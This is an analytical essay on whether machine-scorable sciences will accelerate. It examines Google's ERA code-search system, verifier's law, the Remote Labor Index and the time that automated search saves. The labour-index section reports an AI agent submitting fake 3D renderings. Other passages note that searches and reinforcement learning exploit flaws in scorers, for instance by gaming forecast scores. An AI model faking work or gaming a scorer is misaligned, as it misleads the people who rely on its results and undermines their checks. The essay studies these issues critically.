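# Will machine-scorable fields of science accelerate sharply? The argument from automated search and the evidence

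## The claim, its terms and its four premises

Some scientific work produces results that a computer can score. A program can measure how close a forecast came to what happened, or how far a formula lies from the right answer. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (September 2025), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google described an AI system that writes scientific programs, scores them and rewrites the promising ones. They wrote that the system cut the time needed to explore a set of ideas "from weeks or months, to hours or days". They also believed that fields whose solutions machines can score are "on the precipice of a revolutionary acceleration".

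The authors removed the word "revolutionary" from the paper during peer review at *Nature*, which released the referees' reports and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*. One referee objected that the paper overstated its case by implying that the method "solves scientific problems", when five of its six test tasks were exercises in predictive modelling. After a first revision, the same referee still declined to recommend the paper. The complaint was not about the word "revolutionary" itself, but the authors then softened broad claims throughout the manuscript. Their response of 30 April 2026 says that they changed "revolutionary" to "significant". In the same revision, they changed "superhuman" performance to "expert-level". Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that *Nature* had published the paper on 19 May 2026. By then Google had named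 the system Empirical Research Assistance (ERA).

In the revised text, Aygün and colleagues describe a "significant acceleration" and keep the line about hours and days. Neither adjective comes with a number or a date, so anyone testing the claim has to decide how large a speed-up would count.

### The terms

Forecasting hospital admissions is a convenient example because the ERA team worked on it and the scoring is public. Every week, dozens of expert teams send predictions of new COVID-19 admissions to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. Each team covers 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. For each place and week, it gives a median and a set of ranges, with the probability that the true count will fall inside each range.

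This is a *scorable task*, meaning that a computer program can give any proposed solution a number, called the *score*, that measures how good it is. The *scorer* is the program together with the data it needs. Here the scorer compares each forecast with the admissions that hospitals later recorded.

The Hub uses the weighted interval score, which is lower, and so better, for narrow ranges that contain the true count. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. Suppose a team gives an 80 per cent chance that a state will see between 100 and 140 admissions. The score for that range is its width, 40, plus a penalty if the true count falls outside it. The penalty is the distance of the miss multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability that the team left outside the range, here 0.2. With 150 admissions, the miss is 10, the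 penalty is 100 and the total is 140. The full score is calculated from 11 such ranges by multiplying each range's score by its own α/2, adding up the results and half the error of the median, and dividing the sum by 11.5.

The *goal* is what the scientist wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A hospital manager, for example, wants enough beds and staff on the day they are needed. In *When are predictions useful?*, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) tried to include this goal in the scoring of forecasts. For each of 42 hospitals in Maryland, they estimated how many COVID-19 beds it could add or remove between the day of the forecast and the day it referred to. Up to that limit, a larger error makes a forecast less useful. Beyond it, the forecast is useless however large the error. The weighted interval score, by contrast, keeps rising as the error grows.

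Even two standard scores can rank the same forecasts in opposite order. Bracher and colleagues compare one forecast centred on 60 cases with a narrower one centred on 80, and suppose that 190 occur. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, favours the wider forecast, at −9.37 against −9.69 (higher is better). The weighted interval score favours the narrower one. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the values as 88.9 for the narrower forecast and 105.3 for the wider one (lower is better). For planning beds, Bracher and colleagues lean towards the narrower forecast, because its pessimistic scenario called for 128 beds and the wider forecast's called for 118. Both were far below 190, but 128 was closer.

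*Empirical software* is software written to maximise a measurable quality score, typically a fit to existing observations. (Where lower is better, as here, one can flip the sign.) A *candidate* is a proposed solution, usually a piece of code; in the example it is a program that reads past admissions and prints a forecast. *Automated search* is a loop in which a program proposes candidates, scores them and uses the results to propose better ones. In ERA, a large language model proposes the candidates. Such a model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, and it can write both prose and code. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025), the user has to supply a description of the problem, a way of scoring and suitable data, and may add ideas from the literature.

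A search that tries hundreds of candidates may find one that fits its data by luck. Researchers guard against this with *held-out data*, which they keep from the search and use only to test its result. In the admissions study, each search could score its candidates on six weeks of forecasts, and the team then tested the winner on the next three. The first search used forecasts dated from 5 October to 9 November 2024, and its test used those from 16 to 30 November. Thirteen more searches followed at later points in the season.

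The Hub also serves as a *benchmark*, a task with agreed data and an agreed scoring rule on which groups can compare their methods. Benchmarks allowed the ERA team to say that its programs had reached expert level.

### Three things that "acceleration" can mean

The simplest meaning is that single tasks get done faster, which can be checked by timing them. Qian-Ze Zhu, one of the paper's co-authors, uses the word this way in *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research*, a news item from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). Zhu says that a method that might once have taken a week to implement can now run in parallel with others in a few hours. The paper's phrase about hours and days also refers to the speed of single tasks.

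A field's output can also grow, meaning it produces more methods, forecasts or proofs in a year. Faster tasks make this likely but don't guarantee it, because scientists may spend the time they save on something else. By May 2026, Dorfman and Brenner had counted eight manuscripts that applied ERA to particular scientific problems. These manuscripts are output, but they came from one company's researchers and their collaborators, and we can learn little about a whole field from a count of manuscripts.

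Solving a scientific problem may also require understanding. The referee who complained of overclaiming held that, strictly speaking, it involves reasoning about theory, mechanisms or mathematical frameworks. The revised paper takes much the same position and distinguishes optimising predictive models from "genuine scientific discovery".

A later use of ERA, to model the neural activity of a simulated larval zebrafish, shows that a model can predict a system's behavior without capturing its mechanism. Aygün and colleagues report that the search, run without constraints, produced models that predicted the activity through statistical shortcuts. It recovered the mechanism that drove the circuit only when the researchers supplied the wiring diagram.

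The same could happen with admissions. Programs might take hours to produce instead of months, and the Hub might receive twice as many good ones, without epidemiologists learning any more about why a wave begins when it does. In the claim, "progress" in scientific fields could mean greater output or better understanding, and evidence for one need not support the other.

### The argument

It takes several assumptions to get from quick programs to a quick field. Aygün and colleagues do not set them out as a list, but their case needs something like the following:

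1. On scorable tasks, automated search reaches expert-level solutions much faster than people do.
2. A higher score means a better solution.
3. Much of the field's work is scorable, or scientists can make it so.
4. That work is what limits the field's pace.

So the field accelerates sharply.

Fast search alone only makes tasks faster. If scores are also trustworthy and scorable work is common, the field should produce more good solutions. The field as a whole will move faster only if the work that search speeds up was also holding back the rest. If progress means understanding, the scores must also track good explanations, which requires much more than tracking good fit. All four premises come in degrees. "Much faster" and "much of the field's work" could each be slightly true or very true, and a sharp acceleration probably requires all four premises to be very true of the same field at once.

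The premise about speed requires a comparison with the best that specialists have managed on the same task, tested on held-out data. The result also depends on whether the time counted includes the human work before and after the search. Someone must define the task and write the scorer beforehand, and someone must read the winning code afterwards. According to the reply to the referees, this reading takes time, though far less than inventing the methods would have. In *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a developer of both genomics tools and epidemic forecasts recognises the complaint that human work is slow, writing that anyone in these areas knows how long it takes to test ideas, compare methods and debug.

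The premise that a higher score means a better solution depends on *score validity*, which is how closely the score tracks the goal across the candidates that the search can produce. Covering all of those candidates is demanding, because a score may sensibly rank the few dozen programs that epidemiologists write and still go wrong on the hundreds of odd ones that a search will try. As an example, another referee pointed out that in some stretches of the epidemic, a program could improve its score a good deal just by predicting a low, constant number with little uncertainty. The authors replied with plots of their forecasts over the whole season, to show that the gains did not come only from quiet weeks. The premise also requires that gains carry over to new data and do not come from a flaw in the scorer.

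The claim that much of a field's work is scorable rests on a hypothesis in the first version of the paper, that scorable tasks are "ubiquitous in science". The paper supports this hypothesis with its authors' combined experience and with examples, including three Nobel Prizes in Chemistry (1998, 2013 and 2024) for work that empirical software made possible. It does not measure how much of any field's work is scorable.

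The words "or scientists can make it so" matter because many tasks have no ready-made score. One group of ERA users wanted an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical thread-like defects in space. They had no observations to fit, so they scored each proposed formula by how closely it matched a precise numerical calculation at randomly chosen settings, and that was enough to guide the search. In their supplement to the *Nature* paper, Aygün and colleagues say that inventing such a score takes expertise and creativity, and that scientists will often have to revise it when the search maximises the score without achieving the goal. This work can be slow. For a test on difficult integrals, the team checked every problem by hand, which limited them to 38 problems.

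The claim is also ambiguous, because it covers only fields "where solutions can be scored by machines". Read strictly, this condition makes the third premise true by definition and leaves open which fields qualify. Forecasting admissions plainly qualifies, but epidemiology as a whole may not, because it also includes field investigations and vaccine trials. A defender can always make the premise safer by defining the field more narrowly, but the claim then covers less of science.

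The last premise, about what limits a field's pace, comes from the paper's opening claim that the slow, manual writing of software is often the bottleneck in discovery. A third referee pointed out that the authors had given no data for this. They responded by citing, among other work, a 2009 study by Hannay and colleagues, in which scientists spent over 30 per cent of their time developing software. Taken alone, that figure supports only a modest speed-up. If software development went from 30 per cent of a project's time to none and everything else stayed the same, the project would take 70 per cent as long, making it about 1.4 times as fast.

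The authors' stronger argument is that software is so slow to write that scientists never try most of the alternatives, so part of the loss is in ideas that nobody tests. No survey of working hours would measure that. The premise holds only if some of those untested ideas matter to the field and no other step is just as slow. Fresh admissions figures, for instance, come out once a week however fast the search runs. In their reply to the referees, the authors themselves placed a large part of scientific reasoning in "getting to the question", which comes before there is anything to score.

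## Ease of checking as a predictor of where AI advances

The ERA team's claim is an instance of a more general idea, that AI improves fastest on tasks where good answers are easy to tell from bad ones. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, starts from the fact that checking an answer can take much less work than producing one. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in moments. Engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether it works.

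Other tasks lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good. Wei says many scientific hypotheses are also easier to propose than to test.

"Verifier's law" is Wei's name for the rule that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The essay calls the two "proportional". It then goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. How verifiable a task is depends on five conditions:

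| Condition | A task that meets it | A task that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Filling in a sudoku | Writing a beautiful poem |
| Speed: a check takes a few seconds | Writing a program that must pass ready-made tests | Finding a healthier diet |
| Scalability: many checks can run at once | Writing code that many computers can test in parallel | Designing a building that an expert must inspect |
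| Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks quality | Proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check | Designing a logo to a list of requirements, which a poor logo can also meet |
| Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Packing shapes into the smallest space | Answering a maths question that has one right answer |

Wei uses the packing problem as an example of a task that meets all five conditions. The goal is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Most AI benchmarks fail only the last condition, because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many questions still gives a graded score.

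Low noise is close to what the previous section called score validity, so verifier's law already includes a condition that the ERA argument needs as a separate premise. A field with a misleading scorer is not verifiable in Wei's sense.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a maths competition, and a good set of tests lets people check code without reading through it. The physicists who studied cosmic strings scored formulas against a precise numerical calculation. Nobody can score a new forecast of hospital admissions until the hospitals report, but past data let people score a program's forecast of last year's admissions at once.

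### Training and search

The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes two ways that easy checking helps AI, one of which is through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a scorer marks the attempts, and the training process adjusts the numbers inside the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Wei argues that neural networks learn most when the five conditions hold, because the process can then make many adjustments, each based on plenty of information.

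The other route is search, which needs no new training because the scores are used only to select which candidates the model works on next. AlphaEvolve, an earlier Google system, runs an automated search on a single problem, as ERA does. Wei describes it as a very clever form of guess-and-check. The search produces a better solution, but the model is no more capable than before, and the next problem needs its own search.

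Training changes the model, so its benefits can carry over to tasks that nobody has scored. A model that practises on competition problems needs the answer key only while it practises. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that the skill might transfer because training rewards a model for noticing its own mistakes and backtracking, which it can still do without a key. This is plausible, but the essay has no data on how far the skill transfers.

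Training a model requires many checkable problems, but these need not include the problem one wants to solve. Search requires a way to check solutions to that particular problem. Verifier's law is worded as a claim about training, even though its best example, AlphaEvolve, relies on search. The ERA claim depends on search.

Wei also points out that AlphaEvolve can be said to overfit to a single problem, and that this does no harm when only that problem matters. This applies to packing hexagons, but overfitting can harm admissions forecasts because they have to work for future weeks.

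### Is checking really easier?

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the intuition behind this argument, that checking a solution is easier than producing one. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of them are hard to solve. According to the post, people get the intuition from problems of this kind. But these problems show only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy, which is a much less impressive claim.

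The post's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no algorithm can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

One commenter replied that this difficulty comes from borderline cases. Someone asked to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make it twelve inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard to judge, but the judge can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

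Another commenter would require a proof along with the program, and would reject any proof that was too hard to check. A third example from the comments shows why this helps. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as a product of two primes is very hard because it requires factoring. If the producer also supplies the primes, most of that difficulty disappears.

Sending work back is a weaker defence against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool the checker. Pressing this point, one participant said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. The commenter who brought up the sand pile conceded that it is harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, but said that a correct claim that code has a security flaw is usually easy to confirm. Someone else objected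 that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left.

None of this refutes verifier's law, which makes predictions only about tasks that are easy to check, but it does count against assuming that most tasks are of that kind. The advice to send things back helps with automated search up to a point, because a scientist can reject every unclear candidate and lose only a few good ones. However, a search that maximises a score is somewhat like an adversary, because it will find whatever the scorer wrongly rewards. Reinforcement learning has the same tendency.

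### "Proportional" to what?

Nobody has measured the relation Wei calls "proportional" between how verifiable a task is and how easily AI can be trained to do it. Wei gives no unit for either, and no way to weigh a fast but noisy check against a slow but reliable one. The essay's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, there are too few hard-to-verify benchmarks to show whether AI does worse on them. Easily checked tasks also tend to involve text and code, and training on vast amounts of both may explain part of AI's success.

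The law can also become circular. If AI keeps failing at a task that looked easy to verify, a defender can say that the task was impossible or that the check was noisier than it seemed. If AI succeeds at a task that looked hard to verify, the defender can decide that it was verifiable after all. Wei does predict that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions, but a defender could still explain a failure by calling the problem unsolvable. A fair test would grade tasks on the five conditions before looking at how AI progressed on them.

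### The Remote Labor Index

The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to allowing such a test, because the paper said at launch, when AI could do almost none of the work, that machines could not score it. The benchmark contains 240 projects that human professionals, most of them freelancers, had completed in areas such as architecture, game development and product design. The projects had taken 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent, a model that can use a computer and work through many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators find its work at least as good as the professional's.

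The team first tried detailed checklists, but work could meet the checklist items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Automated graders could not handle the variety of files and software. So three people judged each project, and an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average.

That is far too slow to meet Wei's condition of a few seconds, and it is expensive to scale. But three such evaluations take 34 minutes in total, about a fiftieth of the time the average project took. These projects are therefore much easier for a person to check than to produce, but they lack a scorer that a machine can run.

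It is less clear whether they meet the condition of objective truth. The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether work was acceptable, but nearly every project failed, which made agreement likely. When they compared the work of two AI agents, they agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance.

The best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, though it should have stayed low if AI advanced only where machines could score the work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5 per cent. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent, with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent each. The AI commentator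 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, took Fable 5.2's score alone as proof that the model could handle tasks that had been impossible before.

Better models explain only part of the rise. By July, according to Xinzhiyuan, the evaluation included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was up to $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, credited this loop with turning extra spending into better work. The loop amounts to a search in which the agents, lacking a proper scorer, supply their own rough checker, much as *Rethinking Verifiability* proposes.

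The Center also tried using AI models in place of the human evaluators. After calibration on older agents, the AI judges ranked the agents in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings, which could only be caught by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Like the agents, the judges were weak at using professional software. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) makes the general point that a second model may add little credibility to the first where checking is nearly as hard as solving.

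### Are scorable fields special?

A defender of verifier's law could explain the rise in several ways. Training on checkable tasks such as coding may have carried over to design work. Companies may have trained their models on human ratings, which are slow and noisy but still provide a signal. Models also learn by imitating human work, which requires no scorer. That might be why the few early successes that Mazeika and colleagues found included logos, advertisements and sound effects, where taste matters a good deal. We can't tell from the index which explanation is right. But if skills carry over as freely as the first explanation suggests, ease of checking does little to predict where AI will advance next.

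Other tests from November 2026 gave mixed results. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5 but lost to it in head-to-head comparisons, by 1,785 points to 1,800. Mowshowitz noted that Opus 5.5 kept its lead on this and one other test where a judge assesses the work. That fits verifier's law, but the margin was small, and on the Remote Labor Index, which also relies on judges, Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as Opus 5.5. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard the group expects of employees.

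The index also leaves out work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that requires a team or contact with the client. A person can judge the remaining work in minutes. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is good evidence that AI can advance quickly without a machine scorer, but not evidence about hypotheses that take years to check, like the one about the diet.

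Scorable fields therefore seem to have less of an advantage than verifier's law implies, at least for the general abilities of models, but they keep a large advantage for search. If a search tried 500 candidates on one freelance project and three people judged each, the judging would take about 285 hours, roughly ten times as long as the average professional needed to do the job.

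## Automated search: how it works and how much time it saves

A search with the code repository *ERA* can try hundreds of candidates on one problem because a computer scores each one, often within minutes. The user supplies two functions. One produces a new candidate from an existing one, typically by prompting a language model, and the other runs the new candidate and returns its score. The search then adds one candidate at a time until it has completed the number of rounds the user set.

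### One round of the search

Each round goes as follows:

1. The search picks one of the programs it has already tried.
2. It builds a prompt from the description of the task, the chosen program, and the score and output logs from that program's run.
3. The language model replies with a rewritten program in Python. In the paper's experiments the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
4. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm, runs the new program.
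5. The scorer gives the result a number, and the new program joins the others.

The programs form a tree, with the first program as the root and each rewrite branching off from the program it came from. Each point in the tree is called a *node*. The authors told a referee that a node is a piece of code, not a research idea, and that ideas enter only through the prompt.

The team developed the system on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The prompts can be simple. The prompt for a contest about machine failures contains the contest's name, an explanation of the scoring, a few lines of each data file and a request for complete code that will produce a submission.

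Many rewrites fail. Aygün and colleagues published the whole tree from a search for a program that labels land cover in aerial images. Of the first 50 candidates, 22 scored minus infinity, presumably because they crashed or produced nothing the scorer could use. The best score rose in steps, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true labels. It was 0.226 at the second candidate and reached 0.756 at the 49th, which used a stronger image-recognition network as its first stage. It reached 0.794 at the 130th, which made predictions for several altered copies of each image and combined them.

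The authors also mention, as an amusing observation, that when the model has trouble raising the score, it tries to improve the code instead.

### Choosing the next candidate

The simplest rule would be to rewrite the best program every time, but the search could then get stuck on a program that no rewrite improves. ERA uses a rule called PUCT, which calculates a value for every node *u* in the tree *T* and picks the node with the highest value:

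**RankScore(u) + c × P × √N_total / (1 + V(u))**

- **RankScore(u)** is the program's place in the ranking of all programs so far, rescaled so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. With |T| programs in the tree, it equals (rank − 1) / (|T| − 1), counting up from the worst.
- **V(u)** is the node's number of visits: one for the program itself and one for every program that descends from it.
- **N_total** is the sum of the visits of all the nodes.
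- **P** is 1/|T|, the same for every node.
- **c** is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The team tuned it on Kaggle contests and settled on 1 for all tasks.

The first term favours programs that score well. The second is a bonus for programs that the search has rarely built on.

Suppose a search starts from a root *r*, rewrites it twice to get *a* and *b*, and then rewrites *b* to get *d*. Program *b* scores best, followed by *d*, *a* and *r*. The visits add up to 8, so c × P × √N_total is 1 × 1/4 × √8, or about 0.71. Each node's bonus is this number divided by 1 + V(u).

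| Node | Visits | RankScore | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| a | 1 | 1/3 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| d | 1 | 2/3 | 0.35 | 1.02 |

The search therefore rewrites *b* again. If the new program beats *b*, the search moves on to that one. If it scores below *d*, the search rewrites *b* again. After three such failures, *b* has a value of 1.10 and *d* a value of 1.13, so the search rewrites *d* next.

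The bonus is small in a large tree. In a tree of 500 programs with an average of 19 ancestors each, the visits add up to 10,000, and a program that the search has never rewritten gets a bonus of 0.1. Such a program must rank in roughly the top tenth to overtake a leader that has already been rewritten many times. So late in a run the search works almost entirely on programs that already score well, though it switches between them.

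The rule uses ranks because raw scores have different scales on different tasks, and the team would otherwise have had to tune *c* for each task. But the rule ignores the size of a lead. In the search on difficult integrals, where a perfect score is 0, one rewrite raised the best score from −2.07 to −0.884. The rule gave it the same rank score as a rewrite that had taken the lead by a tiny margin.

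PUCT comes from DeepMind's game-playing programs, including AlphaZero, and Aygün and colleagues had to change it for ERA. A Go position has a limited number of legal moves, and AlphaZero works down from the root of the tree, choosing a move at each level. There is no such limit on the ways to rewrite a program, because a language model can always write another version. ERA therefore compares all the nodes in the tree directly and can choose any of them next. It also doesn't need to estimate an eventual outcome, as AlphaZero does during a game, because running a program gives its score immediately.

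### Where the ideas come from

By default, the model relies on what it learned in training, but the user can also put a research idea into the prompt. One of the paper's main tasks was to combine single-cell data (measurements of gene activity in individual cells) from different laboratories or batches. The program has to remove differences between the batches without erasing real biological ones. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the papers on nine published methods for this, asked for a short summary of each, and put each summary into the prompt for a new search.

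To forecast hospital admissions, the team used the short descriptions that other groups had written of their models for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. One describes a model that predicts admissions using data from the previous six weeks. The team turned these descriptions into instructions by adding "Use a" or "Use an" at the start.

Other ideas came from Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the literature, and Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses. People filtered the proposals by hand before any search began.

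The team also combined methods in pairs. It took the best program from each of two finished searches and asked Gemini to explain how their principles differed. It then ran a new search with a prompt that included this explanation and an instruction to combine the best parts of both. Eleven single-cell methods gave 55 pairs, and eight forecasting methods gave 28. In both tasks, about four in ten of the hybrids beat both of the methods they combined.

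So the search can start from a method that people spent years developing, instead of having to find every idea by trial and error, and the prompt specifies which two methods to combine. The search itself turns an idea into working code and then improves that code hundreds of times.

### Evolving programs

The idea of improving programs automatically is much older than language models. In *genetic programming*, a computer keeps a population of programs and measures the fitness of each. It copies the fitter ones with random changes, or swaps fragments of code between them. Most random changes break the program or do nothing useful, whereas a language model can make purposeful changes, such as replacing one statistical method with another.

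According to one referee, researchers first used language models simply to replace the random changes in genetic programming. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, applied the approach to mathematics. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic evaluator checks them, and only those that pass stay in the pool. AlphaEvolve generalised FunSearch. A different group at Google developed it independently of ERA, mainly for mathematical problems.

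The replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File* name two differences between ERA and these evolutionary systems. Evolutionary systems discard some programs at each generation, but ERA keeps every program and can return to any of them. They also tend to start from a simple program or a fixed skeleton of code, whereas ERA can start from the ideas in a paper.

It is unclear how much the first difference matters. ERA's developers say that internal comparisons found the performance of ERA and AlphaEvolve "largely similar". They agree with a referee that ERA needs fewer attempts than evolutionary systems, but say they are still testing this and aren't ready to make a definitive statement. In their Kaggle tests, ERA did better than AIDE, an earlier tree search that uses a language model. They credit ERA's ability to go back to other candidates when one line of rewrites stops improving.

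The paper says that the algorithm is not its main novelty. If anything, this supports the claim about scorable fields. If quite different searches do about equally well, the speed-up doesn't depend on one company's method, and other groups can expect similar results from their own searches.

### Searching or just sampling

A much simpler method, called *best-of-N*, is to give the model the same prompt N times and keep the best answer. The answers differ because language models choose their words partly at random. If best-of-N did as well as ERA, there would be no reason to use the tree.

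Whether keeping earlier progress saves time should depend on the problem. Suppose a good program needs five separate improvements, and each has a one in 20 chance of turning up in any given attempt. If the chances are independent, all five will turn up together about once in 3.2 million (20⁵) attempts. If the search keeps each improvement it finds, it will take about 20 attempts per improvement, or 100 in total. But if the program needs only one improvement, both methods will take about 20 attempts.

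The search on aerial images looks more like the first case, because its gains came from one change after another. But a stronger model might get several of these changes right in its first answer, which would narrow the gap.

Aygün and colleagues compared methods by their average position on the public leaderboards of 16 Kaggle contests. Tree search did substantially better than the best of 1,000 separate answers, and a single answer did worse still. One referee asked for a comparison at equal cost. The referee also asked for one in which the best-of-1,000 method received the advice that people had written for the search, because that advice might explain the search's better results.

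The authors replied that they had compared tree search with best-of-N and with greedy methods, with and without such advice, and had found a significant difference, but they gave no figures. In their letter of April 2026, they announced a new table comparing best-of-N with tree search on single-cell data and hospital admissions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not give the results.

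The Kaggle comparison is fair evidence that search beats sampling on that kind of task, but weaker evidence for scientific tasks, because the team had spent about six months tuning the system on Kaggle contests. Beating best-of-N also doesn't show that tree search is better than other ways of building on earlier results. Another referee suggested using the existing trees to work out what would have happened if the search had always rewritten the newest program, or always the best one. The team replied by explaining again why search beats best-of-N.

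### When the score stops rising

The paper reports that the best score in all its studies levelled off after 300 to 1,000 nodes, a pattern called *saturation*. The searches generally stopped there, although those on hospital admissions ran to 2,000.

As is usual, later candidates improved the best score only slightly in the aerial-image search. It was 0.793 after 102 candidates and rose to 0.815 over the next 900 or so.

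It can be hard to tell saturation from a pause, though. In the search on integrals, the best score reached −2.10 at candidate 361 and had risen only to −2.07 by candidate 617. Someone watching might reasonably have stopped the search there, but candidate 687 then brought the jump to −0.884, which the ranking rule ranked no differently from a small gain. The remaining 300 or so candidates added very little. In the search that produced the best single-cell program, the most important change came at attempt 429 of 500.

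Saturation also depends on the starting idea. The paper describes saturation as the point where the model cannot improve the score further "given the way we are searching", and a new idea in the prompt can lead to a better result. In the single-cell study, every search had the same 500 attempts, but only 40 of the 87 methods beat everything on the public leaderboard. Chance also played a part, since repeat runs of the same method differed by about 5 per cent.

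If automated search reaches its limit within a day, further progress has to come from better ideas, better models or a better scorer. People still do some of this work. When the team built a general program for forecasting time series, the first search reduced the error to 0.82, measured against a simple baseline. The team then allowed the program more configurations and advised the model to use a software library of public holidays, and the error fell to 0.77. A final search of 500 nodes reduced it to 0.734.

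### From weeks to hours

Aygün and colleagues report that a search through 500 single-cell candidate programs took about seven hours, or one candidate every 50 seconds. According to the supplement, each program ran for eight minutes on average. Running 500 of them one after another would take 67 hours, so about ten must have been running at once.

The supplement gives the average running time for all six tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from these averages and exclude the time the model takes to write the code.

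| Task | Candidates in one search | Minutes to run one candidate | One at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult integrals | 1,000 | 1.5 | 25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Hospital admissions | 2,000 | 1.2 | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Single-cell data | 500 | 8.0 | 67 hours | 7 hours |
| Aerial images | about 1,000 | 16.4 | 11 days | 27 hours |
| General time series | about 1,000 | 53.3 | 37 days | 4 days |
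| Zebrafish brain activity | about 1,000 | 192.2 | 133 days | 13 days |

"Hours or days" therefore fairly describes a single search on most of these tasks if the user has several machines. The zebrafish task, where each candidate has to train a model of more than 70,000 neurons, would take nearly two weeks even with ten machines.

The single-cell study needed 109 searches: 33 for the eleven starting methods (three runs each), 55 for pairs of those methods, and 21 for ideas from the AI tools. At seven hours each, they would take 32 days if run one after another. A company like Google can run many at once, but a small laboratory may not be able to.

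The costs look modest, at least for a large laboratory. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens. For each single-cell candidate, the model read about 16,200 tokens and wrote about 4,200, so a search of 500 candidates used about ten million tokens. A search on hospital admissions used about 26 million because it had four times as many candidates. Half of the tasks ran on ordinary processors and half on NVIDIA Tesla T4 graphics chips. The team also tried the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, but decided that its slightly better results weren't worth the extra cost.

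The "weeks or months" in the claim are much less certain. They are the authors' own estimate, because nobody timed a human team on the same tasks. The paper compares the quality of ERA's programs with that of experts' programs, but it doesn't record how long the experts took. The estimate is plausible and agrees with Zhu's remark that a method might once have taken a week to implement. But specialists now have AI coding assistants too, so a fair test would time a team that used them.

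The estimate also leaves out the human work before and after the search. To find suitable data for the single-cell search, the team filtered a public collection down to 22 datasets, inspected them and chose one. After the searches, experts read the winning programs to check that they used the methods in the prompt.

This limits the saving on the whole task. Suppose a team needs a week to build a scorer, eight weeks to explore ideas and a week to check the result. If a search does the exploring in seven hours, the project shrinks from ten weeks to a little over two. That makes it about five times as fast, which is a large gain but far smaller than the speedup in the exploring alone.

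Automated search saves more time when scientists can reuse a scorer. All 109 single-cell searches used the same one, which relied on measures from an existing benchmark. A scientist with a new kind of problem has to build a scorer from scratch.

Outsiders may also have to build some of the system. One referee complained that the released code was a generic search algorithm, without the sandbox, the scoring infrastructure or most of the prompts. The repository now has a complete example from Kaggle and notebooks for two scientific tasks, but users still have to supply the two functions for their own problem.

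### Slow tests

All these times depend on how long it takes to test one candidate. If each test took a day, 500 tests in sequence would take 500 days, and if each took a week, they would take more than nine and a half years. Writing code faster would then make almost no difference to the total time.

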